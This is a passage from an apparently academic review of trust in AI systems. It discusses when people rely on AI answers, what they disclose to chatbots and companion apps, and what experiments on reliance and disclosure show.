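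Self-confidence may matter more for deciding whether to consult a machine than for deciding whether to believe it. Patton cites a 2019 experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer in which the aid was always on, and trust affected reliance but self-confidence did not. Nora might think her assistant is equally good on tax and children's bedtimes, but ask it only about tax because she already knows about bedtimes.

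Workload can increase reliance without increasing trust. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 US Army aviators managed four simulated flight tasks at once. When an aviator's performance slipped, a prompt suggested turning on automation. Aviators were more likely to follow the prompt when they reported a heavier workload, but neither their trust in automation generally nor their trust in this system predicted whether they followed it. Patton also describes a study by Karpinsky and co-workers in which people under a heavier workload trusted the automation less yet spent less time watching the task it was doing, presumably because they had no attention to spare.

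Extra work doesn't always have this effect. In Patton's first experiment, students matched package codes while also dispatching trucks as the trucks filled up. They could turn on an alert for the trucks. Harder codes made students worse at both tasks, but didn't much change how likely they were to turn on the alert. Their confidence in dispatching the trucks didn't fall significantly either, so perhaps they didn't notice that they needed help.

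How hard it is to check an AI's answer affects what people do when they distrust it. In *Show me the evidence*, people who trusted the AI less used the underlying evidence more (a correlation of −0.29). One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". If the AI was right, a measure based on agreement would often record the same reliance for someone who checked the answer as for someone who simply believed it.

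When checking takes too long, a distrustful user has to accept the answer unchecked or do without it. Nora can check a filing date on the court's website in a minute, but checking a summary of a 90-page pension valuation means reading the valuation. She might trust the assistant equally on both but rely on it only for the valuation. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites evidence that the value of explanations, which are supposed to help people check, also depends on how much effort they demand.

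Availability matters when a better source exists but is slow or expensive to reach. Nora's lawyer knows more about custody than the assistant does, but charges by the hour and replies the next day. For a small question, Nora might reasonably accept a somewhat less reliable answer from the assistant now.

People may rely on an AI's answer they hardly trust when they have no alternative. One student, who had called AI "terrible at math", told Pal and colleagues, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". For someone in that position, a small rise or fall in trust would not change whether they used the AI. If their trust fell far enough, though, they could still give up on the problem for the night.

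Fear of being judged also discourages people from asking a human. The students worried about looking incompetent in front of teaching assistants, and one didn't want to bother them. Nora might be embarrassed to ask her lawyer for the third time what "without prejudice" means, and ask the AI assistant instead, even if she trusts the lawyer's answer completely. Pal and colleagues conclude that judgements of competence drive trust while social factors drive reliance, and that the two may operate independently. That seems too strong, because the students could use the AI in place of their teachers only if they thought it was right often enough to be useful.

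### Whether the low correlations are misleading

Trust and reliance could be closely related even if reported trust predicts reliance poorly, because researchers may have measured them badly. McGrath et al. (2025) cite a review that found 30 separate scales for measuring aspects of trust in technology, and some studies use a single question.

Noise alone could explain the automation results only if it were extreme. By the formula given earlier, a perfect correlation would appear as 0.15 only if about 85% of the variation in each measure were noise. The trust questionnaire in Patton's ship experiment had an internal consistency of 0.87, which suggests that only about 13% of its variation was noise. Self-confidence, which Patton measured with a single question, still predicted use of the aid better than the trust questionnaire did.

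Noise is a more serious problem for the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, because each person made only 15 predictions. Even if everyone had been equally inclined to agree with the AI, chance would have given their agreement rates a standard deviation of up to 11 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 12.5, so chance could account for up to five-sixths of the variation between people. If it accounts for between half and five-sixths, and the trust questionnaire was as consistent as Patton's, the true correlation between trust and reliance would be roughly 0.4 to 0.65, rather than the observed 0.25. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it appears for Spillner and colleagues' conclusion that trust and reliance are distinct constructs, although a correlation of 0.65 would still leave more than half the variation in reliance unexplained.

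The correlation between trust and reliance could also look weak because trust varies too little among the participants in an experiment. They usually all use the same system, and people who refuse to use AI probably don't sign up. If trust varies twice as much among the public as it does in the automation experiments, the standard correction for restricted range would raise a correlation of 0.15 to about 0.29. Patton points out that the experiments made everyone try the aid first, whereas a driver with no trust in a self-driving system may never turn it on.

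In the truck experiment, students who never turned on the alert trusted it less than the others did, but those who turned it on once trusted it about as much as those who turned it on twice. Trust may work partly like a threshold. If so, a correlation among people who have already crossed that threshold would understate how much trust matters. However, the students rated their trust after choosing whether to use the alert, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit what they had done.

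The most convincing objection to predicting reliance from reported trust is that a general attitude usually predicts a particular action poorly, whatever the subject. Someone's opinion of exercise is a poor guide to whether they will go running on Tuesday. Raees and Papangelis describe trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as something people decide case by case. Whether Nora says she trusts her assistant is therefore a poor guide to what she does with one filing date.

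More specific questions seem to predict reliance better. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people made a decision, discussed it with a conversational AI and decided again. Of the several kinds of trust measured, only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance, and the effect was modest. Specific questions may also explain the relatively high correlation of 0.425 in *Show me the evidence*. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to use the same data, says the questionnaire covered intentions as well as beliefs, and interprets it as essentially a measure of "subjective reliance". People's answers may have predicted their reliance partly because some of the questions were about reliance itself.

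That makes it difficult to improve the prediction while still basing it on trust. If researchers asked Nora whether she would enter a date from the assistant in her calendar without checking it, her answer would probably predict her behaviour well. But they would be measuring a trust intention by asking her to forecast her own behaviour. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) credits a three-item trust scale developed by McGrath and co-workers with predicting people's intention to rely on an AI system, which leaves open whether they then rely on it.

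## Disclosing personal information to an assistant

People's forecasts of their own behaviour are a problem for research on disclosure too. Nora has told her assistant what her husband earns and what her lawyer advised, though a year ago she might have said she would never tell a chatbot such things. Researchers can look at what she typed rather than rely on her forecast, but they first have to decide which of it counts as disclosure.

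### What counts as disclosure

Sharing information with an assistant counts as disclosure if someone could do harm by misusing the information or passing it on, however intimate it is. Nora discloses when she types in her bank card number, but usually not when she says which films make her cry.

Psychologists more often study self-disclosure, which is narrower. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, define it as revealing personal thoughts, emotions or experiences to another. When Nora tells the assistant her husband's salary, she isn't self-disclosing in this sense, since the salary is a fact about him. It is still disclosure in the broader sense, but because he bears much of the risk, it is weaker evidence of her trust than sharing a comparable fact about herself would be.

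Some people are careful about what they tell an assistant about others. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act like a friend or partner. One user shared what was going on in the lives of family and friends. Another followed the usual rule for talking about someone who isn't present, and said nothing that would cause a problem if that person found out.

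A pasted work document is a harder case. Suppose Nora, in her job at the insurer, pastes in a claim file and asks for a summary before reading the page that gives the claimant's psychiatric diagnosis. This is disclosure even if she didn't notice the diagnosis, because she has given the assistant information that could harm the claimant. Pasting in a press release would not be disclosure. But we can infer almost nothing about Nora's trust from what she did, because on Luhmann's view, described earlier, a person who never considers a risk has not accepted it.

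The third case is information that nobody stated. Nora never says she is depressed, but she mentions that she is awake at four most mornings and has stopped cooking. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes disclosure, what users communicate, from exposure, what a system can recover from it. For each of 240 profiles from a US health survey, one language model played the person, with instructions to treat personal information as private by default, and a second model acted as a chatbot. A model that had not seen the profiles then read each conversation and guessed 21 attributes, such as age, occupation and history of counselling.

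The model guessed at nine attributes per conversation on average, and its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. It recovered about a third of each profile from one conversation. In the worst case, it inferred that the user was a 43-year-old woman in medical practice who lived with her child, had anxiety and depression, and had recently stopped seeing a counsellor. Allowing three guesses raises the share recovered to 41%, but that is too generous because one attribute, the level of psychological distress, has only three possible values.

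These results show how much a conversation can expose, but not how much of that the user stated outright. Wang and colleagues count an attribute as disclosed whenever the guessing model found evidence for it, so they count a user who says "I'm 43" the same as one who implies it by mentioning a school reunion. The simulated users also differed from real people. The model found evidence of how depressed the user was in 86% of simulated conversations but only 27% of real counselling transcripts, and evidence of the user's sex in 25% of simulated conversations but 86% of real transcripts. Real users may therefore expose fewer symptoms than the simulated users did, and more of the biographical facts that help to identify them.

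It seems best to treat exposure as a consequence of disclosure rather than a further act. Nora disclosed that she sleeps badly. Someone who infers depression from that has learned more than she chose to tell. The inference matters for her privacy, but it isn't extra evidence that she trusts anyone.

### Measuring disclosure

The easiest way to measure disclosure is to ask people how willing they are to disclose. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to chatbots with invented personalities. Seven questions were about how comfortable they felt sharing personal thoughts, feelings and experiences with chatbots. The answers were consistent with one another, but they measure something closer to a trust intention than to disclosure, because a person can feel comfortable but have nothing to confide, or confide despite feeling uneasy.

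A second method is to ask everyone the same sensitive questions. Researchers can then compare groups fairly, which is hard to do with ordinary conversations. If the truth is embarrassing, researchers usually take more admissions as a sign of more honesty. For example, people report more drinking and drug use on a form they fill in alone than to an interviewer. However, researchers can rarely check whether the admissions are true. The method also measures what people will say when asked, whereas Nora brought up her husband's salary herself.

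Researchers can also code real messages for disclosure. In the same study, 237 of the Character.AI users donated chat histories containing 464,687 messages. A language model sorted the messages into three levels: high disclosure (sensitive or emotionally vulnerable content), low disclosure (a mention of the user but nothing sensitive), and no mention of the user. The model agreed with human coders 92% of the time.

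This scheme suits a study of well-being, but it would underrate some of Nora's messages. "I haven't slept since he left" would score high and "I'm making lunch" low. "He earns $140,000 and hasn't declared all of it" and the claim file could do the most damage, but both would score zero because they aren't about her.

Fiction can also be mistaken for disclosure. Romantic role-play appeared in 68% of the donated sessions, and role-play involving illicit or taboo scenarios in 31%. In one session, according to a machine-written summary, the user shared "their own experiences and methods for creating high-purity meth". Zhang and colleagues classify this as role-play, probably correctly, but a coder who saw only a few messages could take it for a confession.

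The donated conversations are also unlikely to be typical. Users chose which ones to share and could remove sensitive parts first, and those who said they were more willing to disclose to chatbots were more likely to donate. Donating a chat history is itself a disclosure, so this is some evidence that the questionnaire predicts disclosure. But the recipient was a university and the donors received $20, so it doesn't show that the questionnaire predicts what people type to a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues use the questionnaire to study well-being and the coded messages to describe what people talk about. Comparing each person's questionnaire answers with their messages would be a more direct test.

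Counting messages also misses how a conversation develops. Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Small Talk*, use a five-level scale that runs from small talk to emotional vulnerability. Their examples, in order, are getting a latte, some design sketches, a fondness for handling prototypes, doubts about wanting a promotion, and feeling "like a fraud waiting to be exposed". The scale measures how deep a disclosure is, not how harmful it could be. A message reaches the top level only if it is deeply revealing in at least two of three ways (informational, cognitive and emotional), so a bank card number could never reach it.

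That study also used simulated users, and it examined how language models respond to disclosure. It found that a model's reply to a given level of disclosure can depend on what the user revealed earlier, especially in whether the model accepts or challenges the user's view of things. This matters for measurement because a real user's tenth message is partly a response to the assistant's first nine, so a count of what the user disclosed reflects both the user and the assistant. If Nora tells one assistant more than another, the reason may be that it asked more questions. Researchers have built chatbots specifically to extract personal data.

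### The privacy calculus and the privacy paradox

The privacy calculus, the best-known explanation of why people disclose personal information, holds that they weigh the benefits against the risks. Dinev and Hart (2006), in *An Extended Privacy Calculus Model for E-Commerce Transactions*, tested a version on 369 people. Concern about privacy made people less willing to provide the personal information needed to buy things online. Trust in the internet and interest in what it offered made them more willing, and together could outweigh the perceived risk.

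The model resembles the one by Mayer and colleagues, in which a person acts if trust exceeds perceived risk, but it adds the benefit as a separate term. Trust is therefore only one of several things that can lead to the same disclosure. Nora might tell the assistant about her finances because she is confident that the records are safe, or she might do so without that confidence because a good settlement proposal is worth a great deal to her.

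Dinev and Hart measured people's intention to provide information, which may not reliably predict what they disclose. *Privacy attitudes and privacy behaviour* (2015), a review, describes a gap between how much people say they care about privacy and how little they do to protect it. In one study it cites, internet users valued their browsing history at about seven euros. Researchers call this gap the privacy paradox, a term the review credits partly to Patricia Norberg and co-workers, who found in 2007 that people disclosed more than they had said they would.

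Some of this may not be paradoxical. General concern about privacy should predict a particular disclosure poorly, for the same reason that general trust in an assistant predicts reliance on one filing date poorly. *Breaking the Privacy Paradox* argues, more fundamentally, that disclosing something does not necessarily compromise privacy. Patients tell doctors their symptoms and still care a great deal about privacy, because they expect the doctor to share the information only where appropriate. The theory of contextual integrity develops this idea. If Nora expects the same of her assistant's provider, her disclosures are consistent with her privacy concerns, although her expectation may be wrong.

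That objection doesn't explain why people would say they will withhold something and then reveal it. They may forget about the risk when the moment comes. TeachPrivacy's *Privacy Paradox* describes an experiment by the economist George Loewenstein and two colleagues in which students who received strong promises of confidentiality revealed fewer personal details than other students. A promise ought to increase trust, but it may also have reminded the students that there was something to worry about. If so, people sometimes disclose more when they aren't thinking about trust.

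### Telling a machine instead of a person

Long before chatbots, researchers noticed that people admit more to computers than to interviewers, particularly about anything illegal or shameful. Suzanne Weisband and Sara Kiesler, who combined the early studies, suggested that answers seem to "disappear" into the computer. But any of several differences between talking to a computer and talking to a person could be responsible.

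Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014), in *It's Only a Computer*, isolated one of them. Each participant had a health interview with an animated woman on a screen, who asked questions aloud, such as "How easy is it for you to get a good night's sleep?", and nodded at the answers. The researchers told some participants that a computer program controlled her, and told the others that a colleague in another room was watching and choosing what she said. Whatever participants were told, a person controlled her in some interviews and a program in the rest.

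Those who believed they were talking to a program reported less fear that the interviewer would judge them, averaging 16.5 compared with 18.6 for the others. They also scored lower on a test of how much people try to make a good impression (56.3 compared with 59.8). Whether a person was really in control made no difference to either measure. One participant who had heard about the observers said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

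The paper reports a difference in fear of 0.75 standard deviations, but the effect is probably smaller, since the paper's other figures imply about 0.4. The analysis also left out more than a third of the 239 people recruited, many of them because they hadn't believed what the researchers told them. People who doubt that a computer is in control may differ from those who doubt that a human is, so dropping both can make the remaining groups less comparable.

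Gratch and colleagues also note that they had only participants' self-reports, with no direct measure of disclosure and no data on trust or privacy. A journal article from the same team, led by Gale Lucas, fills part of that gap. According to USC Today, the university's news site, people were more honest about their symptoms when they believed no human was observing. *Sharing information with AI (versus a human) impairs brand trust* (Lefkeli, Karataş and Gürhan-Canli, 2024) summarises the article as finding that people also showed more emotion.

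Both groups in the experiment were talking to the same institution, through the same microphone and camera, and both were told that the system would preserve their anonymity. If participants became more open only because nobody seemed to be watching, then people can disclose more without having any more confidence in whoever keeps the records. The experiment can't confirm this, since some participants may have taken "computer" to mean that nobody would ever see the recording.

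Sundar and Kim (2019), in *Machine Heuristic*, found that something much closer to trust did affect disclosure. They asked 160 people to book a flight through a chat agent that was either a human or a machine, and the agent then asked for their credit card details. People who strongly believed that machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans were more willing to give the details to the machine than people without that belief. Both groups were about equally willing to give them to a human. The belief therefore seems to have made people more willing to disclose to the machine in particular, rather than more open with everybody.

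However, the outcome was again an intention. Participants reported whether they intended to provide their card details, according to Penn State's account of the study, *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*. They lose nothing by refusing in an experiment, or by agreeing if no money will leave their account. A credit card number is also an unusual kind of secret because people aren't ashamed of it. The fear of judgement that Gratch and colleagues studied therefore hardly applies, and the main remaining concern is security.

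In an online experiment with 222 people, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Actual Self-disclosure to Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots*, varied how human-like a chatbot was and observed what people disclosed, rather than asking what they would disclose. Earlier research had found that people trust human-like chatbots more and have fewer privacy concerns about them, and so intend to disclose more. In this experiment, privacy concerns reduced actual disclosure, but trust in the chatbot did not necessarily increase it. Zhang and Zhu conclude that sharing information follows different mechanisms from intending to share it.

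The result fits the privacy paradox and suggests that studies of intentions may have exaggerated how much trust matters. But it is a null result, and an experiment with 222 people could miss a modest effect. Privacy concerns also made less difference when the information was more sensitive, although that is when one would expect people to act on them. Perhaps so many people withheld the sensitive information, whatever their privacy concerns, that the worried ones could not differ much from the rest. If so, an effect of trust on the disclosure of sensitive information would also have been hard to detect, unless trust was strong enough to overcome the general reluctance.

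It is also unclear whether making a chatbot more human-like increases disclosure. Zhang and Zhu found that it can make users feel closer to the chatbot but may also unsettle them. Lefkeli and colleagues summarise a study in which people disclosed more to a voice-only computer than to a human-like character or a human interviewer. A human face may make people feel watched, which would remove some of the advantage of talking to a machine.

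### Trusting the chatbot but not the company

Fear of judgement is about the listener, while confidence in a provider is about what happens to the records afterwards. Chiu and Foote describe this distinction using the communication researcher Philipp Masur's terms, horizontal privacy (from the other party in a conversation) and vertical privacy (from the institution that runs the service). On social media, these involve different parties, so a user might hide a photograph from an aunt but not from Facebook. With a chatbot, the company that runs the service also runs the other party in the conversation.

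The interviewees often felt safe in the horizontal sense. One explained that with a companion chatbot "there's no risk at all of someone like her telling somebody". A friend who hears about Nora's divorce may think less of her or mention it to her husband's sister, but her assistant has no contact with the sister. With many embarrassing subjects, people fear telling someone they will meet again. A chatbot removes nearly all of that risk but doesn't make the records any safer.

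Views of the companies were much more mixed. One interviewee said they worried more about the company than about the technology, another was confident that the provider would use the data "wisely and prudently", and a third didn't much care. Several were more afraid of the company losing their conversations than of it keeping too much, because they didn't want their companion to forget them.

People also acted on the difference by discussing their health and relationships but holding back full names, photographs and social security numbers. Four used fake names. A user who describes a breakdown in detail under a false name is confiding in the chatbot while protecting themselves from the company. Their trust is hard to describe with a single level because they would score high on emotional depth but low on identifying details.

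Such precautions may protect people less than they expect. One interviewee felt that text was safe to share because, unlike a photograph, it couldn't be traced back to them. The experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that text alone can reveal someone's age, occupation and family situation. Precautions are also harder to take with a problem like Nora's. She can call herself Anna, but the settlement terms and the hearing date would still identify her.

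Chiu and Foote interviewed 15 people who had recently used an AI companion, some of them recruited from an online forum for fans of the companion app Replika. A few said they had never shared anything private with a companion, but the sample included nobody who avoided companions altogether. The interviews show that some users distinguish the chatbot from the company, but not how many do. The same people might treat a general assistant differently. One said they were more careful with ChatGPT, which seemed like a "very intelligent box", than with a companion that felt more like a person. This suggests that affection for a chatbot may also encourage disclosure, a question for experiments on affect-based trust.

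Other users don't seem to make the distinction. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for their mental health. Participants mistakenly believed that the laws protecting what patients tell a licensed therapist, such as the US health privacy law HIPAA, also covered their chats. They tended to mistake the chatbot's apparent empathy for a human therapist's accountability. They also undervalued emotional information compared with financial details or their location.

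These people had some confidence in how companies would treat their records, but it rested on a mistake. On a questionnaire about trust in the provider, they might score the same as someone who had read the privacy policy and found it satisfactory. Correcting the mistake might change what they disclosed and have no effect on the person who had read the policy, so the reasons for people's confidence are at least as useful to know as its level.

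### Whether disclosing to an AI lowers trust in the company

While trust may lead people to disclose information, Lefkeli and colleagues studied the reverse, asking how disclosing information to a company's AI affects people's trust in that company. They report that, across two pilot studies and nine experiments with 2,887 people, participants trusted a company less after disclosing information to its AI than after disclosing it to a human employee.

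In a typical experiment, 188 people imagined phoning their bank about interest rates and telling either an AI or a human about their savings. Average trust in the bank was 5.07 in the AI group and 5.60 in the human group. In another experiment, with 301 people and an unfamiliar brand, the averages were 4.04 and 4.54. Lefkeli and colleagues' explanation is that people assume an AI will share their information with a larger audience, which makes them feel exploited. The effect was smaller when the company assured people that their information was confidential or when the AI seemed more human.

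Combined with the interviewing experiment, this raises the possibility that replacing a person with a machine makes people both more open and less trusting of the company. That would be stronger evidence for separate dimensions than an ordinary dissociation, in which only one of the two changes. Promises of confidentiality might have the opposite effect, helping a company keep its customers' trust but making people more guarded, as the students in Loewenstein's experiment were. Both possibilities are speculative because each combines results from experiments with different people and tasks.

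Disclosure may also not be the cause of the lower trust. Everyone in the two experiments above imagined disclosing something, so their lower trust may only reflect a dislike of companies answering the phone with an AI. One of the pilot studies included people who disclosed nothing. They rated the audience for a call with an AI at 3.87 out of 7, slightly higher than the 3.68 given by people who imagined disclosing their contact details. People seem to expect an AI to have a large audience whether or not they tell it anything personal.

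The only test that didn't rely on an imagined scenario used Google advertisements for a fictitious financial adviser. People clicked on 1.97% of the ads that invited them to share financial information with human staff and 0.88% of those that mentioned an AI. There were only 31 clicks in total, roughly 23 for human staff and 8 for the AI. Those who didn't click may have doubted that an AI could manage their money, which is a concern about reliance. Clicking on an ad also doesn't disclose any financial information.

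The findings also seem to conflict with those of Sundar and Kim, whose participants were more willing to give card details to a machine if they believed machines were secure. Both could be right, since Sundar and Kim found the effect only among people who held that belief strongly, and the average customer may not. Customers may also give a card number willingly but think a little less of the company for having a machine ask.

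### Disclosing out of need

A sceptic could argue that people tell an assistant about their troubles because they need help and can't get it without explaining the problem. Disclosure would then be evidence only of need, and including it in a study of trust would be a mistake.

People may confide in a chatbot even if they think the company behind it probably won't protect their secrets, because talking still seems worth it. Kwesi and colleagues report that about 60% of American mental health professionals have no room for new patients, and the people they interviewed found chatbots easier to reach and less intimidating than professional care. In the Character.AI survey, people with fewer close friends and relatives were more willing to disclose to chatbots. One of Chiu and Foote's interviewees talked to a companion to avoid burdening other people.

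But need can't explain everything. The interviewing experiment assigned people to groups at random, so those who believed a human was watching should have needed help about as much as the others, yet they were more afraid of being judged. Something other than need made them more afraid, though it may have been embarrassment rather than distrust. Need also doesn't explain why the same companion users who discussed their health withheld their photographs. They were responding to risk, which they judged partly by how they expected the company to behave. In the Character.AI survey, social network size, age, gender and relationship status together explained only about 3% of the variation in willingness to disclose. Network size is a crude measure of need, but this result doesn't support the idea that need alone explains disclosure.

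The objection is better understood as being about how much a disclosure reveals. A disclosure is evidence of trust only to the extent that people who trust the assistant are more likely to make it than people who don't. Suppose that, among people with a minor problem, 60% of those who trust an assistant would describe the problem to it, compared with 20% of those who don't. Those who trust it are then three times as likely to disclose. Among desperate people, the figures might be 95% and 85%. Those who trust the assistant are then only about 1.1 times as likely to disclose, so a disclosure is hardly evidence of trust.

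With the same invented figures, though, silence becomes more informative as need increases. Among people with a minor problem, 40% of those who trust the assistant say nothing, compared with 80% of those who don't, so silence is twice as likely from someone who distrusts it. Among the desperate, the figures are 5% and 15%, so silence is three times as likely. If Nora badly needed advice about a threat her husband had made and still wouldn't mention it to the assistant, her silence would be a fairly strong sign that she distrusted the assistant or its provider.

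Researchers could also separate the information a task requires from what people volunteer. To draft a holiday schedule, the assistant needs the children's school dates and how far apart the parents live, but it doesn't need to know about the affair. If Nora mentions the affair anyway, she has some reason other than the schedule, and may have needed to tell somebody.

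## Studies that measure reliance and disclosure together

Most studies of reliance (whether people would act on a machine's answers) or disclosure (what they would tell it) measure only one of the two. Comparing results between the two kinds of study therefore means comparing different people, tasks and machines. Workplace researchers, by contrast, have measured both in the same people since 2003, when Nicole Gillespie presented the Behavioral Trust Inventory at a conference.

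### The Behavioral Trust Inventory

The inventory has ten questions, all beginning "How willing are you to". Five are about reliance, such as depending on a leader for support in difficult situations. The other five are about disclosure, such as sharing personal feelings or discussing problems at work that someone could use against you. People answer from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely), with a particular leader, colleague or group in mind.

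Despite its name, the inventory measures intentions to trust, not behaviour. Its reliance scale also partly measures delegation, because one item is about depending on others to handle an important issue on your behalf.

Gillespie expected willingness to rely on someone to depend mostly on how able they seem, and willingness to confide in them to depend mostly on how much they seem to care. In Gillespie's own samples, however, the reliance and disclosure scales correlated at 0.61 to 0.71, so they shared 37% to 50% of their variation.

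For *Dimensionality of trust*, Heyns and Rothmann (2015) asked 539 employees of three South African companies to complete the inventory about their direct leader. They left out one disclosure question that had caused problems in their earlier research. A model with separate factors for reliance and disclosure fitted the answers well, but there was little support for the idea that the two have separate causes. Beliefs about the leader's ability were only slightly more closely related to reliance than to disclosure, and beliefs about the leader's benevolence did not show the expected link to disclosure in particular.

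The survey may have been unable to separate the causes, because employees who thought their leader was able usually also thought the leader was kind and honest. The correlations between these beliefs ranged from 0.78 to 0.91. Employees had reported to the same leader for more than ten years on average, which is long enough to form one overall opinion. An experiment can test which belief affects which outcome by using invented people who are competent but cold, or kind but incompetent.

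### Competence and closeness

*Effects of Cognition-based and Affect-based Trust Attitudes on Trust Intentions* (Gill, Vreeker-Williamson and colleagues, 2024) reports three such experiments. In Study 1, 224 Canadian students imagined leading an important project at an architecture firm while facing growing demands at home. A junior consultant called Peter would help them finish the project.

To change cognition-based trust, the researchers had half the students read that Peter had an A average, a professional attitude and a record of good work, often on time. The rest read that he had a C average, no professional attitude and a record of poor work, often late. To change affect-based trust, the researchers also had half the students read that they liked Peter, that he really listened and that he would make the work more enjoyable, while the rest read the opposite. The researchers randomly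 assigned each student to one of the four possible descriptions.

The students then read ten scenarios based on Gillespie's questions. In one, they have to miss a meeting and could let Peter give their presentation. In another, trouble with their partner is affecting their work, and they could tell Peter about it. They rated how willing they would be to do so in each scenario, from 1 to 9.

Students were more willing to rely on the competent Peter than on the incompetent one (5.94 vs. 5.04), but no more willing to confide in him (5.08 vs. 5.11). They were more willing to rely on the Peter they felt close to (5.78 vs. 5.16) and much more willing to confide in him (5.91 vs. 4.12).

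The table gives the results of all three experiments as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| | Competence on reliance | Competence on disclosure | Closeness on reliance | Closeness on disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (224 students) | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 1.31 |
| Study 2 (238 students) | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
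| Study 3 (354 workers) | 1.87 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 1.98 |

In Study 1, the estimated effect of competence on disclosure was 0.01, a fairly convincing null result. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.25 to 0.27, so any effect was probably small. The disclosure questions were sensitive enough to register a change, because closeness changed the answers a great deal.

In the three experiments, competence changed reliance without changing disclosure, and closeness changed both, but nothing changed disclosure alone. So a single level of trust could still explain Study 1. Gill and colleagues suggest that confiding in a colleague is riskier than relying on one for work. If so, on the model of Mayer and colleagues, competence might raise trust enough for people to entrust Peter with the presentation but not with the story about the partner, while closeness might raise it enough for both.

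Study 2 repeated the experiment with a colleague called John and new descriptions. This time competence slightly raised willingness to disclose, but closeness had about four times the effect.

In Study 3, Gill and colleagues asked full-time workers in North America to write about someone they had worked with who fitted a description, such as a person who was competent and well prepared but had no interest in helping them and was not a friend. The workers then imagined facing the ten situations with that colleague. The researchers excluded fifty people who had described the wrong kind of colleague, though including them didn't change the pattern.

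The most informative comparison is between colleagues who had one quality and lacked the other. Study 1 used a 9-point scale, and the other studies used a 5-point scale.

| | Rely on: competent, not close | Rely on: close, not competent | Confide in: competent, not close | Confide in: close, not competent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 5.56 | 5.30 | 4.12 | 5.80 |
| Study 2 | 3.37 | 3.39 | 2.88 | 3.46 |
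| Study 3 | 3.64 | 2.70 | 2.13 | 3.47 |

The students were about as willing to rely on an incompetent friend as on a competent colleague they disliked. Gill and colleagues had predicted this because they thought either kind of trust was enough for reliance. The workers in Study 3 still preferred to confide in the friend, but they clearly preferred to rely on the competent colleague, perhaps because it is easier to picture a real person ruining a presentation.

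That reversal is stronger evidence for separate dimensions than the null result in Study 1. If a single level of trust determined both reliance and disclosure, the colleague people trusted more should have been rated higher on both, however much riskier it is to confide than to rely. Instead, each colleague was rated higher on one. Averaging the two ratings would hide this difference by giving the colleagues nearly the same score (2.9 and 3.1), much as it would have hidden the pattern in Nora's behaviour.

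Within each experiment, people who were more willing to rely on the colleague were also more willing to confide (correlations of 0.49 to 0.51). These correlations alone would not have shown the reversal.

### Problems with the experiments

It is hard to change how competent someone seems without also changing how much people like them, and vice versa. In all three experiments, the descriptions of a close colleague also made that colleague seem more competent, by 0.38, 0.54 and 0.85 standard deviations. Perceived competence may therefore explain some of the effect of closeness on reliance.

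In Study 3, workers who wrote about a competent colleague also reported more affect-based trust, so the spillover ran in both directions. This could explain the whole effect of competence on disclosure in that study. Asking workers to describe a close colleague raised affect-based trust by 4.11 points and willingness to disclose by 1.83. Asking them to describe a competent one raised affect-based trust by 1.34 points. If disclosure rises in proportion to affect-based trust, it should have risen by about 0.6, close to the actual increase of 0.56. This explanation doesn't work for Study 2, where competence barely affected closeness but still had a small effect on disclosure.

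The descriptions also came close to stating the outcome. In Study 2, participants in the high-closeness group read that they felt comfortable sharing their ideas with John, and then said how willing they would be to share things with him. Those in the high-competence group read that his co-workers saw no need to monitor his work closely, and then said how willing they would be to rely on him. The questionnaire on affect-based trust has a similar problem because it includes an item about how the colleague would respond "if I shared my problems". In Study 3, affect-based trust and willingness to disclose correlated at 0.86, so high that the two scales may have measured nearly the same thing.

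Gill and colleagues also point out that the reliance scenarios were all about work, while the disclosure scenarios were mostly about private life. Peter's skill as an architect has little to do with whether he is a good person to tell about a failing relationship. His skill would probably matter more if the secret were a mistake in the drawings that he could help correct. The experiments may therefore have found a difference between work and private life as much as one between relying and confiding.

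### Newcomers getting to know each other

The participants in these experiments read about an invented colleague or recalled one they already knew. In *Getting to know you*, van der Werff and Buckley instead followed 193 trainee accountants who started at the same Irish firm on the same day. In weeks 1, 4, 10 and 12, the trainees filled in Gillespie's inventory about their training group of up to 30 members. They also rated the group's competence, benevolence and integrity.

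Reliance and disclosure were easy to tell apart in participants' answers. A model that treated them as two factors scored 0.98 on a fit index where 0.95 or more counts as good, while a model that combined them into one factor scored 0.86.

Over the twelve weeks, the trainees' average willingness to rely rose from 4.85 to 5.49 out of 7, and their average willingness to disclose rose from 4.11 to 4.97. Growth was fastest in the first three weeks. The trainees were throughout less willing to disclose than to rely.

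The study also found, as Gillespie had expected, that different beliefs predicted reliance and disclosure. In every wave, trainees who thought their group more competent were more willing to rely on it, with coefficients between 0.38 and 0.54. (A coefficient of 0.5 means that when the belief is one standard deviation higher, willingness is half a standard deviation higher, with the trainee's other beliefs held constant.) Perceived competence never significantly predicted disclosure. Perceived benevolence predicted disclosure in every wave, with coefficients between 0.37 and 0.54, but never significantly predicted reliance.

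Unlike the dissociation in Study 1, this pattern runs in both directions, but it comes from a survey, so it can't establish causation. It also depends on adjusting for the trainees' other beliefs. In week 12, the simple correlation was 0.59 between benevolence and reliance and 0.51 between competence and disclosure, and both associations nearly vanish only after the adjustment. Because perceptions of competence and benevolence were closely correlated (0.71 in week 12), the adjusted figures are imprecise, and the study might have missed a modest effect of competence on disclosure.

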